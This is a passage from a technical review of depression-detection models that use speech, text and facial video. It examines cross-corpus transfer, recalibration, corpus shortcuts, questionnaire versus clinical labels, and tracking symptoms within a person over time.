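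| Italian system tested on | People | Audio | Text | Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMDC | 78 | 0.647 (0.768) | 0.400 (0.288) | 0.400 (0.630) |
| E-DAIC | 275 | 0.250 (0.518) | 0.243 (0.553) | 0.238 (0.524) |
| MODMA | 36 | 0.390 (0.482) | 0.265 (0.378) | 0.265 (0.425) |
| PDCH | 62 | 0.472 (0.625) | 0.424 (0.468) | 0.503 (0.520) |

The only respectable result came from audio alone on CMDC, where a model trained on Italian speech was tested on Chinese speech. Adding text lowered the macro-F1 to 0.400, the score the system would get by labelling all 78 people non-depressed. Across the four corpora, fusing the two had a lower macro-F1 than audio alone on three and a lower AUROC on three.

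The text model is partly responsible. Its language network was trained on Italian and can't be expected to work on Chinese or English, so Ishikawa and Duke warn against concluding that audio is generally better than text. The result does show a weakness of late fusion, because the weights are set on the original corpus, where the text model was useful, and don't change when it stops working. A system can't easily detect this failure, though it can detect a missing transcript.

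### Lost ranking and misplaced cutoffs

A low macro-F1 on a new corpus can have two causes. The model may no longer tend to give depressed people higher scores than others, in which case its AUROC is close to 0.5. Or it may still rank them higher, but all the scores have shifted up or down, so the cutoff is in the wrong place.

Suppose two non-depressed people score 0.62 and 0.70, and two depressed people score 0.81 and 0.90. With a cutoff of 0.5, the model calls all four depressed and its macro-F1 is 0.33. With a cutoff of 0.75, it classifies all four correctly. The AUROC is 1 in both cases because it depends only on the order of the scores.

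Developers can correct a misplaced cutoff by recalibrating with labeled recordings from the new setting. They either choose a new cutoff or convert the scores with a curve that always rises. Both methods keep people in the same order, so recalibration can't restore a lost ranking. If that order is unrelated to depression, every cutoff flags about the same share of depressed and non-depressed people, and balanced accuracy stays at about 50%. The developers then need to retrain the model or find better features.

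On this reading, the Chinese text model's main problem on MODMA was its cutoff, since its AUROC was 0.672 but its macro-F1 was only 0.265. On PDCH, where its AUROCs ranged from 0.42 to 0.56, its scores no longer ranked participants reliably, so a new cutoff would have helped little. The Italian system had the same ranking problem on E-DAIC.

Even in the repairable case, an AUROC of 0.672 allows a balanced accuracy of only about 62% at the best possible cutoff, assuming the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. With 36 people, the 95% confidence interval for that AUROC runs from roughly 0.48 to 0.86, so the model may have done no better than chance on MODMA too. Ishikawa and Duke call such comparisons on the small corpora descriptive only. The Italian audio model's AUROC of 0.768 on CMDC is stronger evidence that a model's ranking can carry over to a new corpus, and would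 allow a balanced accuracy of about 70% under the same assumption.

The Italian text model had an AUROC of 0.288 on CMDC, well below the 0.5 expected by chance, so it usually gave non-depressed people higher depression scores than depressed people. Reversing its scores would raise the AUROC to 0.712, but only someone who already had labels from CMDC would know to reverse them.

Recalibration depends on labeled data. Ishikawa and Duke had 274 labeled participants when they chose a lower cutoff for their language model on E-DAIC. A clinic that has just bought a system has no labeled patients and would have to interview some before it could trust the output.

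### Faces in two settings

Researchers have tested video across corpora even less than speech and text. *Context Matters* (Bilalpur, Hinduja and colleagues, 2026) used two collections with very different content. In the first, 148 mothers each spent about 15 minutes trying to resolve a family problem with their young teenager; 73 of the mothers had been treated for depression and had current or recent symptoms. In the second, clinicians interviewed 50 patients up to four times each during treatment for depression, for a total of 135 sessions. A session counted as depressed if the patient's Hamilton score was 15 or higher.

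Bilalpur and colleagues compared two kinds of model. The classical models used a standard classifier on measurements of facial muscle movements and of how the head and face moved. The deep models used embeddings from a network pretrained on nine million face images. They trained and tuned each model using only data from one setting, then tested it in the other.

Balanced accuracy ranged from 47% to 63% within a single setting and from 45% to 54% across settings, where guessing would give 50%. The muscle movements transferred best, at about 54% in both directions. Another model, trained on the patients' head and face motion, had an F1 of 0.66 for depressed mothers and 0 for the others, the same scores it would get by labeling all 148 mothers depressed.

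The drop is small mainly because the models had little accuracy to lose, so the experiment can't show how much a strong video model would lose in a new setting. Bilalpur and colleagues suggest that depression may look different when people talk with their child than in a clinical interview. That is plausible, but the datasets also differed in camera position, in the participants' sex and in the meaning of "non-depressed". The non-depressed mothers had never been treated for depression and had at most mild symptoms, while the non-depressed patients had been diagnosed with depression but their symptoms had fallen below the threshold. There was therefore little reason to expect a model that had learned to pick out depressed mothers to also distinguish patients who were still depressed from those who had improved.

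*Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (2026) reports better transfer from a German randomized trial to E-DAIC than the reverse. Models trained on faces from the trial reached an AUROC of 0.70 on E-DAIC in the best of several configurations. Predictions of severity failed almost completely. Models trained on E-DAIC often put all the German participants in the same class. Bilalpur and colleagues also cite an earlier study of head and eye movement, which found much weaker performance on unseen datasets. Nobody can yet say how well a facial model would do in a new clinic, because there are so few experiments and their results vary so much with direction and task.

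### Training on several corpora at once

Training on several corpora together may help, because the model learns from more languages, tasks and rooms, but it also makes a misleading test possible. In *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026) combined 590 speakers from five corpora in English, Chinese and Italian. The share of depressed speakers ranged from 11% in one Chinese corpus to 52% in ANDROIDS. A model could therefore do fairly well by recognizing the corpus and giving higher scores to everyone from ANDROIDS.

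Polak and colleagues calculated how well. Imagine a program that knows only which corpus a person comes from, and uses that corpus's share of depressed speakers as the person's score. Let Pⱼ be the number of depressed people in corpus j, Nₖ the number of non-depressed people in corpus k, and P and N the totals. The program's AUROC is

[Σ PⱼNₖ over pairs where corpus j has the larger share + ½ Σ PⱼNₖ over pairs with equal shares] / (P × N).

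For example, each of the 58 depressed speakers in ANDROIDS ranks above all 386 non-depressed speakers in the other four corpora and ties with the 54 non-depressed speakers in ANDROIDS. Adding up these comparisons across all five corpora gives an AUROC of 0.697 without using any audio.

When Polak and colleagues mixed the corpora and split them by speaker, models using six sets of speech features had AUROCs from 0.629 to 0.725. When they held out the whole test corpus instead, AUROCs ranged from 0.434 to 0.475, slightly worse than guessing. Features from the multilingual network XLS-R did best in the mixed test and worst on held-out corpora, while a simple set of 88 standard acoustic features did the opposite.

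The features could support the shortcut, since a simple classifier could identify the corpus from them with at least 97.5% accuracy. How much the models relied on the shortcut is less clear. In one experiment, Polak and colleagues removed speakers until 19% of those left in each corpus were depressed. For one network's features, this shrank the gap between mixed and held-out results from 0.206 to 0.023, while removing a similar number of speakers without changing the proportion who were depressed had almost no effect. In another experiment, they shuffled the labels within each corpus, so that only the corpus could predict depression. The gap was then 0.060 on average, which suggests a smaller role for the shortcut. The study used frozen networks and simple classifiers, so fine-tuned systems may behave differently.

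*Towards Stable Cross-Domain Depression Recognition under Missing Modalities* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents SCD-MLLM, a system built around the open language model Mistral-7B. It takes a transcript and a compressed representation of the person's voice and facial movements, and predicts whether the person is depressed. Chen and colleagues trained it on five corpora together and tested it on the official test portion of each. They describe the results as cross-domain generalization, but the system had trained on data from all five corpora.

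The table gives F1 for each combination of inputs. EATD, a Chinese corpus of student volunteers, has no video.

| Corpus | Text | Text and audio | Text and video | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMDC | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| D-Vlog | 0.889 | 0.937 | 0.968 | 0.974 |
| EATD | 0.643 | 0.749 | – | – |
| AVEC 2014 | 0.475 | 0.681 | 0.554 | 0.694 |
| DAIC-WOZ | 0.643 | 0.697 | 0.594 | 0.614 |

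Chen and colleagues scored each corpus separately, so recognizing the corpus could not help the system rank the people within it. Recognizing the corpus could still help the system set a cutoff, because a model trained on labeled examples from all five corpora can learn how readily to answer "depressed" in each one. The model would have no labeled examples from a new clinic.

The perfect score on CMDC also reflects the corpus more than the system. The test set has only 18 people, and two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, also classified all of them correctly from the transcripts alone. On DAIC-WOZ transcripts, their F1 scores were only 0.52 and 0.61. If patients in CMDC describe their illness that plainly, a model trained on it can do well without learning anything subtler, which may be one reason the Chinese text model did so badly elsewhere.

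SCD-MLLM's results with missing inputs are more useful. The system fuses audio and video when it has both. When it has only one, it skips the fusion step and passes that input through the same final layer. Chen and colleagues compared it with separate models, each trained for one corpus and one combination of inputs. With some inputs missing, SCD-MLLM matched or beat those models on all three corpora they compared. However, some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. F1 for text alone on EATD is 0.643 in one table and 0.608 in another, a difference about as large as some of the reported gains.

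Removing an input did not always lower the system's score. On DAIC-WOZ, it scored higher without video (0.697) than with it (0.614), which Chen and colleagues attribute to the many interview questions unrelated to depression. A system that keeps working when a camera fails is useful in practice, but these tests removed inputs from corpora the system was trained on, so they don't show how it would perform on a new one.

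### Tests with better results

In *Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) combined speech and text embeddings to detect depression, training a model on one corpus and testing it on another. Their framework, FEND, also covers Alzheimer's disease and autism. They report strong generalization for depression models trained on English corpora, including DAIC-WOZ, with weighted F1 mostly above 70% to 80%. Models trained on the small MODMA corpus did poorly everywhere.

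Most of FEND's target corpora were unseen, except when a model was trained on DAIC-WOZ and tested on E-DAIC, or the reverse. Those two corpora share the same animated interviewer and possibly some participants.

Weighted F1 makes the FEND results look better than they are because it counts each class in proportion to its size, so the non-depressed majority dominates the score. In FEND's tests within single corpora, several models had a balanced accuracy of exactly 50%, no better than giving everyone the same label. Their weighted F1 was still 69.1% on E-DAIC and 79.6% on EATD. A cross-corpus score of 70% or 80% may therefore mean either that a model has learned something general about depression or that it labels nearly everyone non-depressed.

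The most convincing success involves no recordings. Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, studied 3,021 people in ten European research and clinical settings. They trained a model on 366 inpatients in Münster, Germany, to predict the severity of depression from five variables: general functioning, extraversion, neuroticism, physical complaints and emotional abuse in childhood. They then tested it on nine samples that were not used in training, though two came from the same hospital as the training data.

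The correlation between predicted and self-reported severity was 0.60 across the nine samples, about the same as in cross-validation on the training sample, where an earlier version using all 76 available variables reached 0.57. It ranged from 0.48 in a general population sample to 0.73 among routine inpatients at the Münster hospital. The general population sample had only two of the five variables, and the model had to fill in typical values for the rest. Some clinics measured depression with the BDI and others with the PHQ-9, so Richter and colleagues converted each score to a percentage of the maximum.

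This was an easier task than detecting depression from speech. Everyone in the study had a diagnosis or reported having had one, so the model never had to find depression in people not known to have it. The variables were also closely related to the outcome, since someone who reports many worries and physical complaints on one questionnaire is likely to report more depressive symptoms on another. Richter and colleagues report an accuracy of 80%, but they calculated it from the correlation of 0.60 with a formula (50 + 50 × 0.60) rather than by counting correct classifications.

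The results were less consistent when the researchers classified people. They trained models to identify patients who were severely depressed both before and after treatment, testing each model on a site left out of its training. Balanced accuracy averaged 66%, ranging from 50% at one site to 86% at another.

Still, the study is good evidence that a model in psychiatry can rank patients by severity at new sites. Its inputs probably explain much of why it transfers better than speech and video models. A neuroticism score means roughly the same thing in Münster and Munich, while a voice embedding also reflects the language, the question asked and the room. A clinic could collect Richter and colleagues' five variables with a few forms and a clinician's rating, so a system based on recordings should have to estimate severity better than a model using those variables, at a site it was not trained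 on.

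## Does a questionnaire label tell us who is clinically depressed?

The labels in DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC come from the PHQ-8, a self-report questionnaire, so a model that scores well on these corpora is good at predicting questionnaire results. Whether its predictions would also match a clinician's judgment depends on how much information about a person's illness the yes-or-no label leaves out.

### From illness to label

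People taking the PHQ-8 rate how often eight problems have bothered them over the past two weeks: little interest or pleasure, low mood, poor sleep, tiredness, appetite changes, feelings of failure, trouble concentrating, and unusual slowness or restlessness. "Not at all" scores 0, "several days" 1, "more than half the days" 2 and "nearly every day" 3. The label depends on whether the total reaches the cutoff of 10.

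People's descriptions of their own symptoms leave out some information. In *Deep learning for detecting depression in individuals with and without alexithymia*, Lam, Xian and colleagues (2026) studied 299 adults in Hong Kong, 194 of whom had a current or past diagnosis of major depression. A psychiatrist rated their current symptoms on the Hamilton scale, and most of them also filled in a seven-item depression questionnaire. The two scores correlated at 0.56. The questionnaire's AUROC for identifying people with a Hamilton score of 8 or more was 0.79, but it was only 0.35 among the 50 people with alexithymia, a difficulty in recognizing and describing one's own emotions. Only 15 of those 50 were not depressed, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.18 to 0.52. Because it includes 0.5, which is chance level, the questionnaire may have been useless for this group rather than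 misleading.

Adding up the answers hides which symptoms a person has. To diagnose major depression under the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, a clinician must find low mood or loss of interest, judge that the symptoms cause significant distress or impairment, and rule out other causes such as drugs or physical illness. The PHQ-8 total requires none of these. Someone who sleeps badly and feels exhausted nearly every day (3 points each), and has a poor appetite and trouble concentrating on more than half the days (2 points each), scores 10 without low mood or loss of interest. Many people with a newborn or a chronic illness could give those answers.

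The cutoff then discards most of the remaining information. People who score 9 and 10 may differ in a single answer but fall into opposite classes, while people who score 10 and 24 fall into the same one. Tang, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI in the Wild* that clinicians instead use severity bands. On the PHQ-9, 5 to 9 points means mild symptoms and 10 to 14 means moderate ones. Machine learning papers often label the mild group "healthy". Pattanayak and colleagues, for instance, call everyone below 10 a healthy control. Standard training then penalizes a model equally for giving a high depression score to someone with 9 points or to someone with none.

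Other research groups use different cutoffs. *Ensemble learning with speaker embeddings in multiple speech task stimuli* recruited patients at three Chinese hospitals who had a diagnosis of depression and a PHQ-9 score of at least 5. A patient who scored 7 counts as depressed in that study, but someone with the same score would count as not depressed in E-DAIC.

### Predicting the questionnaire

A model trained on PHQ-8 labels learns to predict how people fill in the PHQ-8. The large language model in Ishikawa and Duke's system explicitly estimates each of the eight answers and adds them up, although the participant could have filled in the form in a few minutes.

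This circularity makes some published comparisons misleading. *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* reviews ten screening studies and concludes that the models perform about as well as the PHQ-9. But nine of the studies measured how well their models agreed with the PHQ-8 or PHQ-9, whereas researchers establish the PHQ-9's own accuracy by comparing it with diagnostic interviews. The review acknowledges that questionnaire labels may distort the results and calls for studies with clinical labels.

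We can learn little about a model's accuracy against a diagnosis from its accuracy against a questionnaire. Suppose a model's label matches the questionnaire's for 80 of 100 people, and the questionnaire's matches a diagnostic interview for 85, roughly the PHQ-9's accuracy at a cutoff of 10. The model then differs from the questionnaire on 20 people, and the questionnaire is wrong about 15. The model's accuracy against the diagnosis could be anywhere from 65%, if these are all different people, to 95%, if the 15 are all among the 20.

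- If these are 35 different people, the model is wrong about all of them, and its accuracy against the interview is 65%.
- If the 15 are all among the 20, the model is right wherever the questionnaire is wrong, and its accuracy is 95%.
- If the two kinds of error are unrelated, its expected accuracy is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 71%.

The upper end is unlikely for a model trained to reproduce questionnaire labels. A person who hides symptoms on the form will probably hide them in a recorded interview too, so the model is likely to repeat many of the form's mistakes. If it reproduced every label, it would be exactly as accurate as the form.

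Some researchers use questionnaire labels even when a corpus includes diagnoses. *Multimodal Gender Fairness in Depression Prediction* (2024) uses PHQ-9 labels for the Chinese corpus CMDC, and Pattanayak and colleagues applied the PHQ-9 cutoff of 10 to MODMA. The choice may have made no difference in MODMA, because the cutoff gives 23 depressed and 29 non-depressed speakers, the same numbers as the diagnoses. Patients tend to score well above 10 and healthy volunteers well below it. The cutoff matters much more when many people score near it.

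### One model, two questionnaires

Whether a model appears to work can also depend on the questionnaire. *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* (Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues, 2026) studied 390 pregnant women in the United States, recruited through an online survey panel at about 22 weeks of pregnancy. The women made four recordings, including a minute of free speech about the pregnancy and a two-minute reading passage, and filled in the PHQ-8 and a modified version of the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale. The Edinburgh scale concentrates on feelings such as sadness, anxiety and being overwhelmed. The PHQ-8 also covers sleep, appetite and energy, which pregnancy can disturb.

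In the main sample of 316 women, total scores on the PHQ-8 and the Edinburgh scale had a correlation of 0.66. With a cutoff of 10 on both scales, the PHQ-8 flagged 56% of the women and the Edinburgh scale flagged 74%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.41. These figures imply that the two questionnaires gave opposite labels to more than a quarter of the women.

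Wiley and colleagues then tested the Depression/Anxiety Model (DAM), an open model from Kintsugi, a voice-screening company that has since closed. DAM is OpenAI's speech recognition network Whisper, fine-tuned on about 863 hours of calls from roughly 35,000 people. Wiley and colleagues did not retrain DAM before testing it on DAIC-WOZ, E-DAIC and speech from the 136 pregnant women whose recordings were long enough.

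| Recordings | Questionnaire | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | PHQ-8 | 0.706 | 0.620 to 0.785 |
| E-DAIC | PHQ-8 | 0.708 | 0.627 to 0.789 |
| Pregnant women | PHQ-8 | 0.510 | 0.411 to 0.609 |
| The same pregnant women | Modified Edinburgh scale | 0.645 | 0.541 to 0.744 |

For the pregnant women, both comparisons used the same recordings and model scores, and only the questionnaire changed. The AUROCs differed by 0.135 (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.248). Wiley and colleagues would have concluded that the model fails in pregnancy if they had used only the PHQ-8. Most studies that test a model on a new population also change the questionnaire, so some apparent failures may be mismatches between labels.

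Wiley and colleagues suggest that DAM responds to emotional distress, while pregnancy raises PHQ-8 scores for reasons unrelated to mood. To explore this, they correlated DAM's score with each of the 17 questionnaire items. The largest correlations were with crying (0.26), sadness (0.21), feeling overwhelmed (0.20) and anxiety (0.19), all from the Edinburgh scale. The largest correlation with a PHQ-8 item was 0.11, for fatigue. Only the correlation with crying remained significant after correction for the number of items tested, and it accounts for about 7% of the variation in DAM's scores.

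The explanation fits these results only in part. DAM's score was almost unrelated to the PHQ-8 item on feeling down or hopeless. If DAM detected emotional distress in general, its score should have correlated with that item too. The score was also unrelated to the Edinburgh scale's two items on enjoyment and looking forward to things, although loss of pleasure is a core symptom of depression.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Wiley and colleagues did not plan it in advance, and its p-value of 0.02 was not corrected for the study's other tests. They describe the result as hypothesis-generating and call for a preregistered replication. The study also used modified scales. The team left out the Edinburgh scale's question on self-harm because no clinician was available to respond. The survey platform offered the same four answers for every item, whereas the published scale has specific answers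 for each, so the team had to rescore the responses. The modified scale was internally consistent, but nobody has validated a cutoff of 10 for it. Since no clinician interviewed the women, the study cannot establish which questionnaire came closer to a diagnosis.

The team's own models, trained on the pregnant women's recordings, did no better than chance. The main model, which combined acoustic features with data about the women's neighborhoods, had an AUROC of 0.494 on its preregistered task, predicting a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more from the reading passage. None of the 16 combinations of speech task and outcome beat chance after correction for multiple tests. A version that used only acoustic features was also near chance on DAIC-WOZ (0.505) and E-DAIC (0.478). DAM's better result against the Edinburgh scale suggests that the recordings contain some signal that the smaller models missed.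 DAM also did better on free speech about the pregnancy (0.653) than on the reading passage (0.544), though the team did not formally test the difference.

### Labels from clinicians

*Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues, 2026) reviews only speech studies whose labels came from a clinician's interview or rating, which excludes DAIC-WOZ and the AVEC corpora. It argues that the PHQ and the BDI are tools for screening and monitoring, so results on labels based on them are not straightforward evidence of diagnostic accuracy.

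The search found 34 eligible studies with 37 evaluations, all but one on depression. The median sample was 118 people; 35% of the evaluations had fewer than 100, and only three had more than 1,000. Chinese recordings were used in 62% of the evaluations, mainly because Chinese groups have released most of the corpora with clinical labels.

Scores were still high with these stricter labels. The median AUROC was 0.86 among the 16 evaluations that reported one. But 25 of the 37 evaluations had no external validation, and many corpora compare patients only with healthy volunteers.

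In social media research, validated labels seem to go with lower model scores. Tang and colleagues reviewed 67 studies and found that 76.5% of the labels came from people or software annotating the posts, 10.3% from self-report scales and only 7.4% from clinicians or medical records. They report that models trained on scales or clinical labels did significantly worse than models trained on annotations. The size of this effect is unclear because the reported test statistic (t = −0.12) does not match the p-value of less than 0.001. The direction is plausible because annotators' labels are circular, since they are based on the same posts the models analyze.

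Chen, Bi and colleagues collected C-MIND, one of the most carefully diagnosed corpora, over more than two years at a Chinese university hospital (*Unveiling the Landscape of Clinical Depression Assessment*, 2025). Two senior psychiatrists interviewed each of the 169 participants and diagnosed major depression in 86; the other 83 were healthy controls. In a separate session, the team recorded sound, video and blood oxygen levels in the front of the brain while participants answered three questions, described pictures and listed items in categories such as fruits or cities.

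Chen and colleagues tried 126 combinations of task, features and classifier. The best had a macro-F1 of 94.1%, using standard acoustic features from the picture descriptions. The test set had only about 34 people, so that score corresponds to roughly two errors. Five other classifiers given the same features scored between 69% and 88%. They did not test any model on another corpus.

In C-MIND's interview task, the best model based on sound scored 91% and the best based on the transcript only 65%, whereas text usually does better than sound on E-DAIC. Much of this difference is probably because C-MIND's interview questions were about something that made the person angry, a meaningful event and a favorite food, so participants had little reason to mention symptoms. GPT-4o, the best of the seven large language models in the study, reached only 60.5% from transcripts, even with instructions on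 what psychiatrists look for.

The patients also spoke much more slowly, averaging 392 words in 172 seconds, while the controls averaged 519 words in 125 seconds. Slowness is a symptom of depression, but medication can also affect speech. *The applicability of the Beck Depression Inventory and Hamilton Depression Scale*, a Hungarian study, excluded people taking antipsychotics partly for this reason. A model trained to separate patients from healthy people may learn the effects of treatment as well as those of the illness.

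Turning clinicians' ratings into a yes-or-no label also requires a cutoff. In PDCH, the results of Ishikawa and Duke imply that raising the Hamilton cutoff from 8 to 24 reduces the number of the 62 patients labeled depressed from 53 to 12. Published studies differ even at the low end of the scale. *InterMind* (2024), which uses a Chinese corpus of 524 people, labels people as depressed from a Hamilton score of 7, while Lam and colleagues start at 8, so a person who scores 7 would get opposite labels.

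PDCH is still a valuable corpus because it includes only patients, so a model cannot succeed just by telling patients from healthy volunteers. This harder task, along with the change of corpus, may explain why the Chinese text model trained on CMDC failed on PDCH.

Testing a model against clinical labels can be circular too. Lam and colleagues trained eight language models on interview transcripts and reported AUROCs from 0.83 to 0.89, compared with 0.79 for the self-report questionnaire. In the alexithymia group, where the questionnaire failed, the models reached 0.79 to 0.96. But the transcripts came from the same Hamilton interviews that produced the labels, so the models were given the answers that the psychiatrist had scored. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can learn to score a psychiatrist's interview, even with patients who struggle to describe their feelings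 on a form. It doesn't show whether the models could detect depression in a conversation without those questions.

### The case for self-report labels

Self-report labels are cheap to collect and easy to repeat, because participants can fill in the PHQ-8 online without a clinician and everyone answers the same questions. The difference in effort is visible in the Hungarian study, where all 218 speakers have a BDI score but only 43 have a Hamilton rating. Diagnostic interviews are rarely done on a large scale. The CONVERGE corpus in Muntean-Codrea and colleagues' review is an exception, with 7,959 participants, but it includes only Chinese-speaking women.

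Clinicians also make mistakes, and two of them may rate the same patient differently. If the errors in questionnaire labels were random, they would partly average out over a large training set, and a model could end up more accurate than its labels. But a model picks up systematic errors, so if tiredness in pregnancy pushes many women above the cutoff, a model trained on their scores will learn to classify tired women as depressed.

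Screening programs already use questionnaires. Wiley and colleagues chose self-report outcomes because prenatal screening usually relies on a questionnaire at a single visit, and a positive result is a reason for further assessment rather than a diagnosis. Predicting the questionnaire result is a sensible goal for a tool that would reach people who never receive the form, but it is harder to justify where a clinic could hand out the form itself.

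Wiley and colleagues recommend that future studies use a structured clinical interview as the main outcome. If interviewing everyone costs too much, researchers could give all participants the questionnaire and interview a random subset. They could then estimate how many of a model's apparent errors are really errors in the questionnaire.

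## Can a model trained on single recordings follow one person over time?

Even a careful diagnostic interview describes a person's condition only around the time it takes place. DAIC-WOZ, E-DAIC and MODMA have only one session per participant, so they can't show whether a depressed person's slow speech is a symptom that will lift with recovery or how that person has always talked. A second recording, made when the person was well, could show which it is.

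Comparing many speakers averages out their lifelong habits, so if the depressed and non-depressed groups are otherwise alike, slower speech in the depressed group is probably related to depression. But a clinic that uses this group difference to monitor a patient assumes that the patient's own speech also slows in bad months, and only repeated recordings of the same patient can test that assumption.

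### An average plus a deviation

Statisticians separate the two kinds of difference by splitting each symptom score into two parts:

yᵢₜ = mᵢ + dᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is person i's score on occasion t, mᵢ is that person's long-run average, and dᵢₜ is how far the score is above or below that average. Differences in m between people make up the between-person variance, and changes in d over time make up the within-person variance. A monitoring tool has to follow the changes within each person.

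Suppose people's average depression scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, and each person's scores vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 3. The total variance is 8² + 3² = 73. A model that always predicts each person's own average explains 64/73 of it, or 88%. This is an R² of 0.88, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than predicting the overall average for everyone. But the model's output for a given person never changes, so if a patient goes from 3 points below their average to 6 points above it, the output shows none of the 9-point deterioration.

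A model could instead track every rise and fall perfectly but without information about anyone's usual level, so it would add each deviation to the overall average. It would explain 9/73 of the variance, or 12%. It would look nearly useless on a leaderboard ranked by R², although it's the better tool for monitoring.

*From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences* (Ganesan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) used 17,051 video diaries from 238 people in a health program for World Trade Center responders. The participants rated their symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) each day for up to 90 days, and a language model estimated each day's rating from the transcript. PTSD is a different illness from depression, but this dataset has an average of 72 labeled days per person, far more than the usual depression corpus.

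Ganesan and colleagues calculated the correlation between predicted and actual ratings in three ways. They pooled all the diaries, they compared each person's average prediction with their average rating, and they calculated a correlation across days for each person and averaged the results.

| Model tested on | All diaries pooled | Between people | Within a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later days of people in the training data | 0.655 | 0.962 | 0.297 |
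| New people | 0.295 | 0.450 | 0.285 |
| Later days of new people | 0.314 | 0.468 | 0.214 |

For people in its training data, the model identified almost perfectly who tended to have severe symptoms, but it only weakly detected when their symptoms were worse than usual. The pooled figure of 0.655 doesn't show this difference. Predictions can even follow each person's changes while ranking people in the wrong order. For three participants whom Ganesan and colleagues use as an illustration, the predictions rose and fell with the actual ratings, yet the people with higher average predictions had lower average ratings.

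The weak signal over time seems to come from words. Yeh and colleagues, who showed how stable pitch and loudness are in DAIC-WOZ, ran the same analysis on 13,600 of these PTSD diaries. A speaker's averages from separate sets of recordings correlated at about 0.98. Within a person, none of the four voice features correlated with that day's symptoms by more than 0.04 in either direction. Some of the daily variation in self-ratings is presumably measurement error, which no model could predict, but that limit applies to words as well.

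### Weekly diaries from patients and controls

*Scalable depression monitoring with smartphone speech using a multimodal benchmark* (Emden, Richter and colleagues, 2026) studies depression over time using 3,151 voice diaries from 284 German speakers, 128 of whom had a current or past diagnosis of major depression. Once a week, an app asked participants how they had felt in the last week, and they answered aloud for one to three minutes. They also filled in the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI) in the app, and the team matched each diary with the nearest BDI score within seven days. The models had to predict that score for people who were not in the training data.

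| Model | Mean error (BDI points) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Same average for everyone | 6.24 | −0.01 |
| Best audio model | 5.54 | 0.06 |
| Best single text model | 4.65 | 0.34 |
| Two text models combined | 4.37 | 0.41 |
| Best text model, patients only | 6.74 | 0.20 |

An R² of 0.41 from a minute or two of ordinary speech is a respectable result, but much of it may come from distinguishing ill speakers from healthy ones rather than detecting when a person is ill. The average BDI was 3.5 for diaries from controls and 12.1 for diaries from patients. Given these averages and the number of diaries in each group, knowing only whether a speaker was a patient or a control would explain about 28% of the variance. The best audio model explained much less.

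Leaving out the controls lowered R² to 0.20. Emden and colleagues describe this analysis as emphasizing fluctuation within a person, but it still mixes variance within people with variance between them. Some of the patients were acutely depressed and others had recovered, so most of the 0.20 could come from telling these two groups apart.

The topics of the diaries show how that might happen. Emden and colleagues sorted the diaries into six themes and compared the average BDI score for each. Work in schools had the lowest average, 2.0 (343 diaries from 45 people), and distress and treatment had the highest, 12.9 (412 diaries from 40 people). A model can learn that people who talk about report cards and staff meetings are usually well. This helps it rank strangers, but it would be misleading for a teacher who becomes depressed and still talks about school. Of the changes the team tried, accuracy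 fell most when they removed the content words from the transcripts and left only words like "and" or "not".

For each participant with at least 10 diaries, Emden and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict how much the BDI score would change from the previous one. The models were near chance at detecting a worsening of 3 or more points, or of 5 or more, and did modestly better at 7 or more. The researchers call these results negative but informative.

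The paper also suggests that the system could help track trends, for instance by flagging people whose scores worsen by 7 to 10 points. The evidence for this is thin. For the best single model, 95% of errors fell between about 12 points too high and 13 too low, so someone with a true score of 15 (mild) could get a prediction anywhere from 2 (minimal) to 27 (moderate). The predicted change between two weeks could still be accurate if the model made the same error for that person each week. But the person-specific models, which were built to predict such changes, mostly failed.

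### Rapid change during sleep deprivation therapy

Depression usually changes slowly, which makes change hard to study. A German team addressed this problem by recording hospital patients who underwent sleep deprivation therapy. The patients stay awake for about 36 hours, and many feel much better within that time, but most relapse after they sleep, so their symptoms can improve and return within four days.

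Wadle, Ebner-Priemer and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Features as Predictors of Momentary Depression Severity*, asked 30 patients to rate their mood two or three times a day for up to 26 days and record a short video about how they felt. Within-patient variation made up 53% of the variance in depression ratings, a much larger share than in the constructed example above. It also made up 64% of the variance in pause length, 43% in speech rate and 34% in how much the pitch varied.

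When patients felt less depressed than their own average, they paused for less time, spoke faster and varied their pitch less. Together, these three features explained only about 2% of the variation in depression ratings. Sleep loss may also affect speech directly, so some of the association could reflect tiredness.

The result for pitch may also depend on the speaking task. Wadle and colleagues describe two earlier analyses of the same 35 patients in treatment. The analysis of reading aloud found that pitch varied more as patients improved, while the analysis of conversation found that it varied less. A rule learned from one speaking task could therefore give the wrong direction of change in another.

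Hartnagel, Emden and colleagues (2024), in *Momentary Depression Severity Prediction in Patients With Acute Depression*, reanalyzed the same recordings using machine learning and 89 speech features. They split the 710 usable recordings from 22 patients into training and test data in five ways. The table gives the highest R² among four learning algorithms for each split.

| How they divided the recordings | Patients in the test data | Best R² |
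|---|---|---|
| Five groups of patients, tested in turn | New | −0.09 |
| One patient left out at a time | New | −3.57 |
| First half of the study against the second | Mostly new | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Every other recording of each patient | Known | 0.34 |
| At random, repeated ten times | Known | 0.31 |

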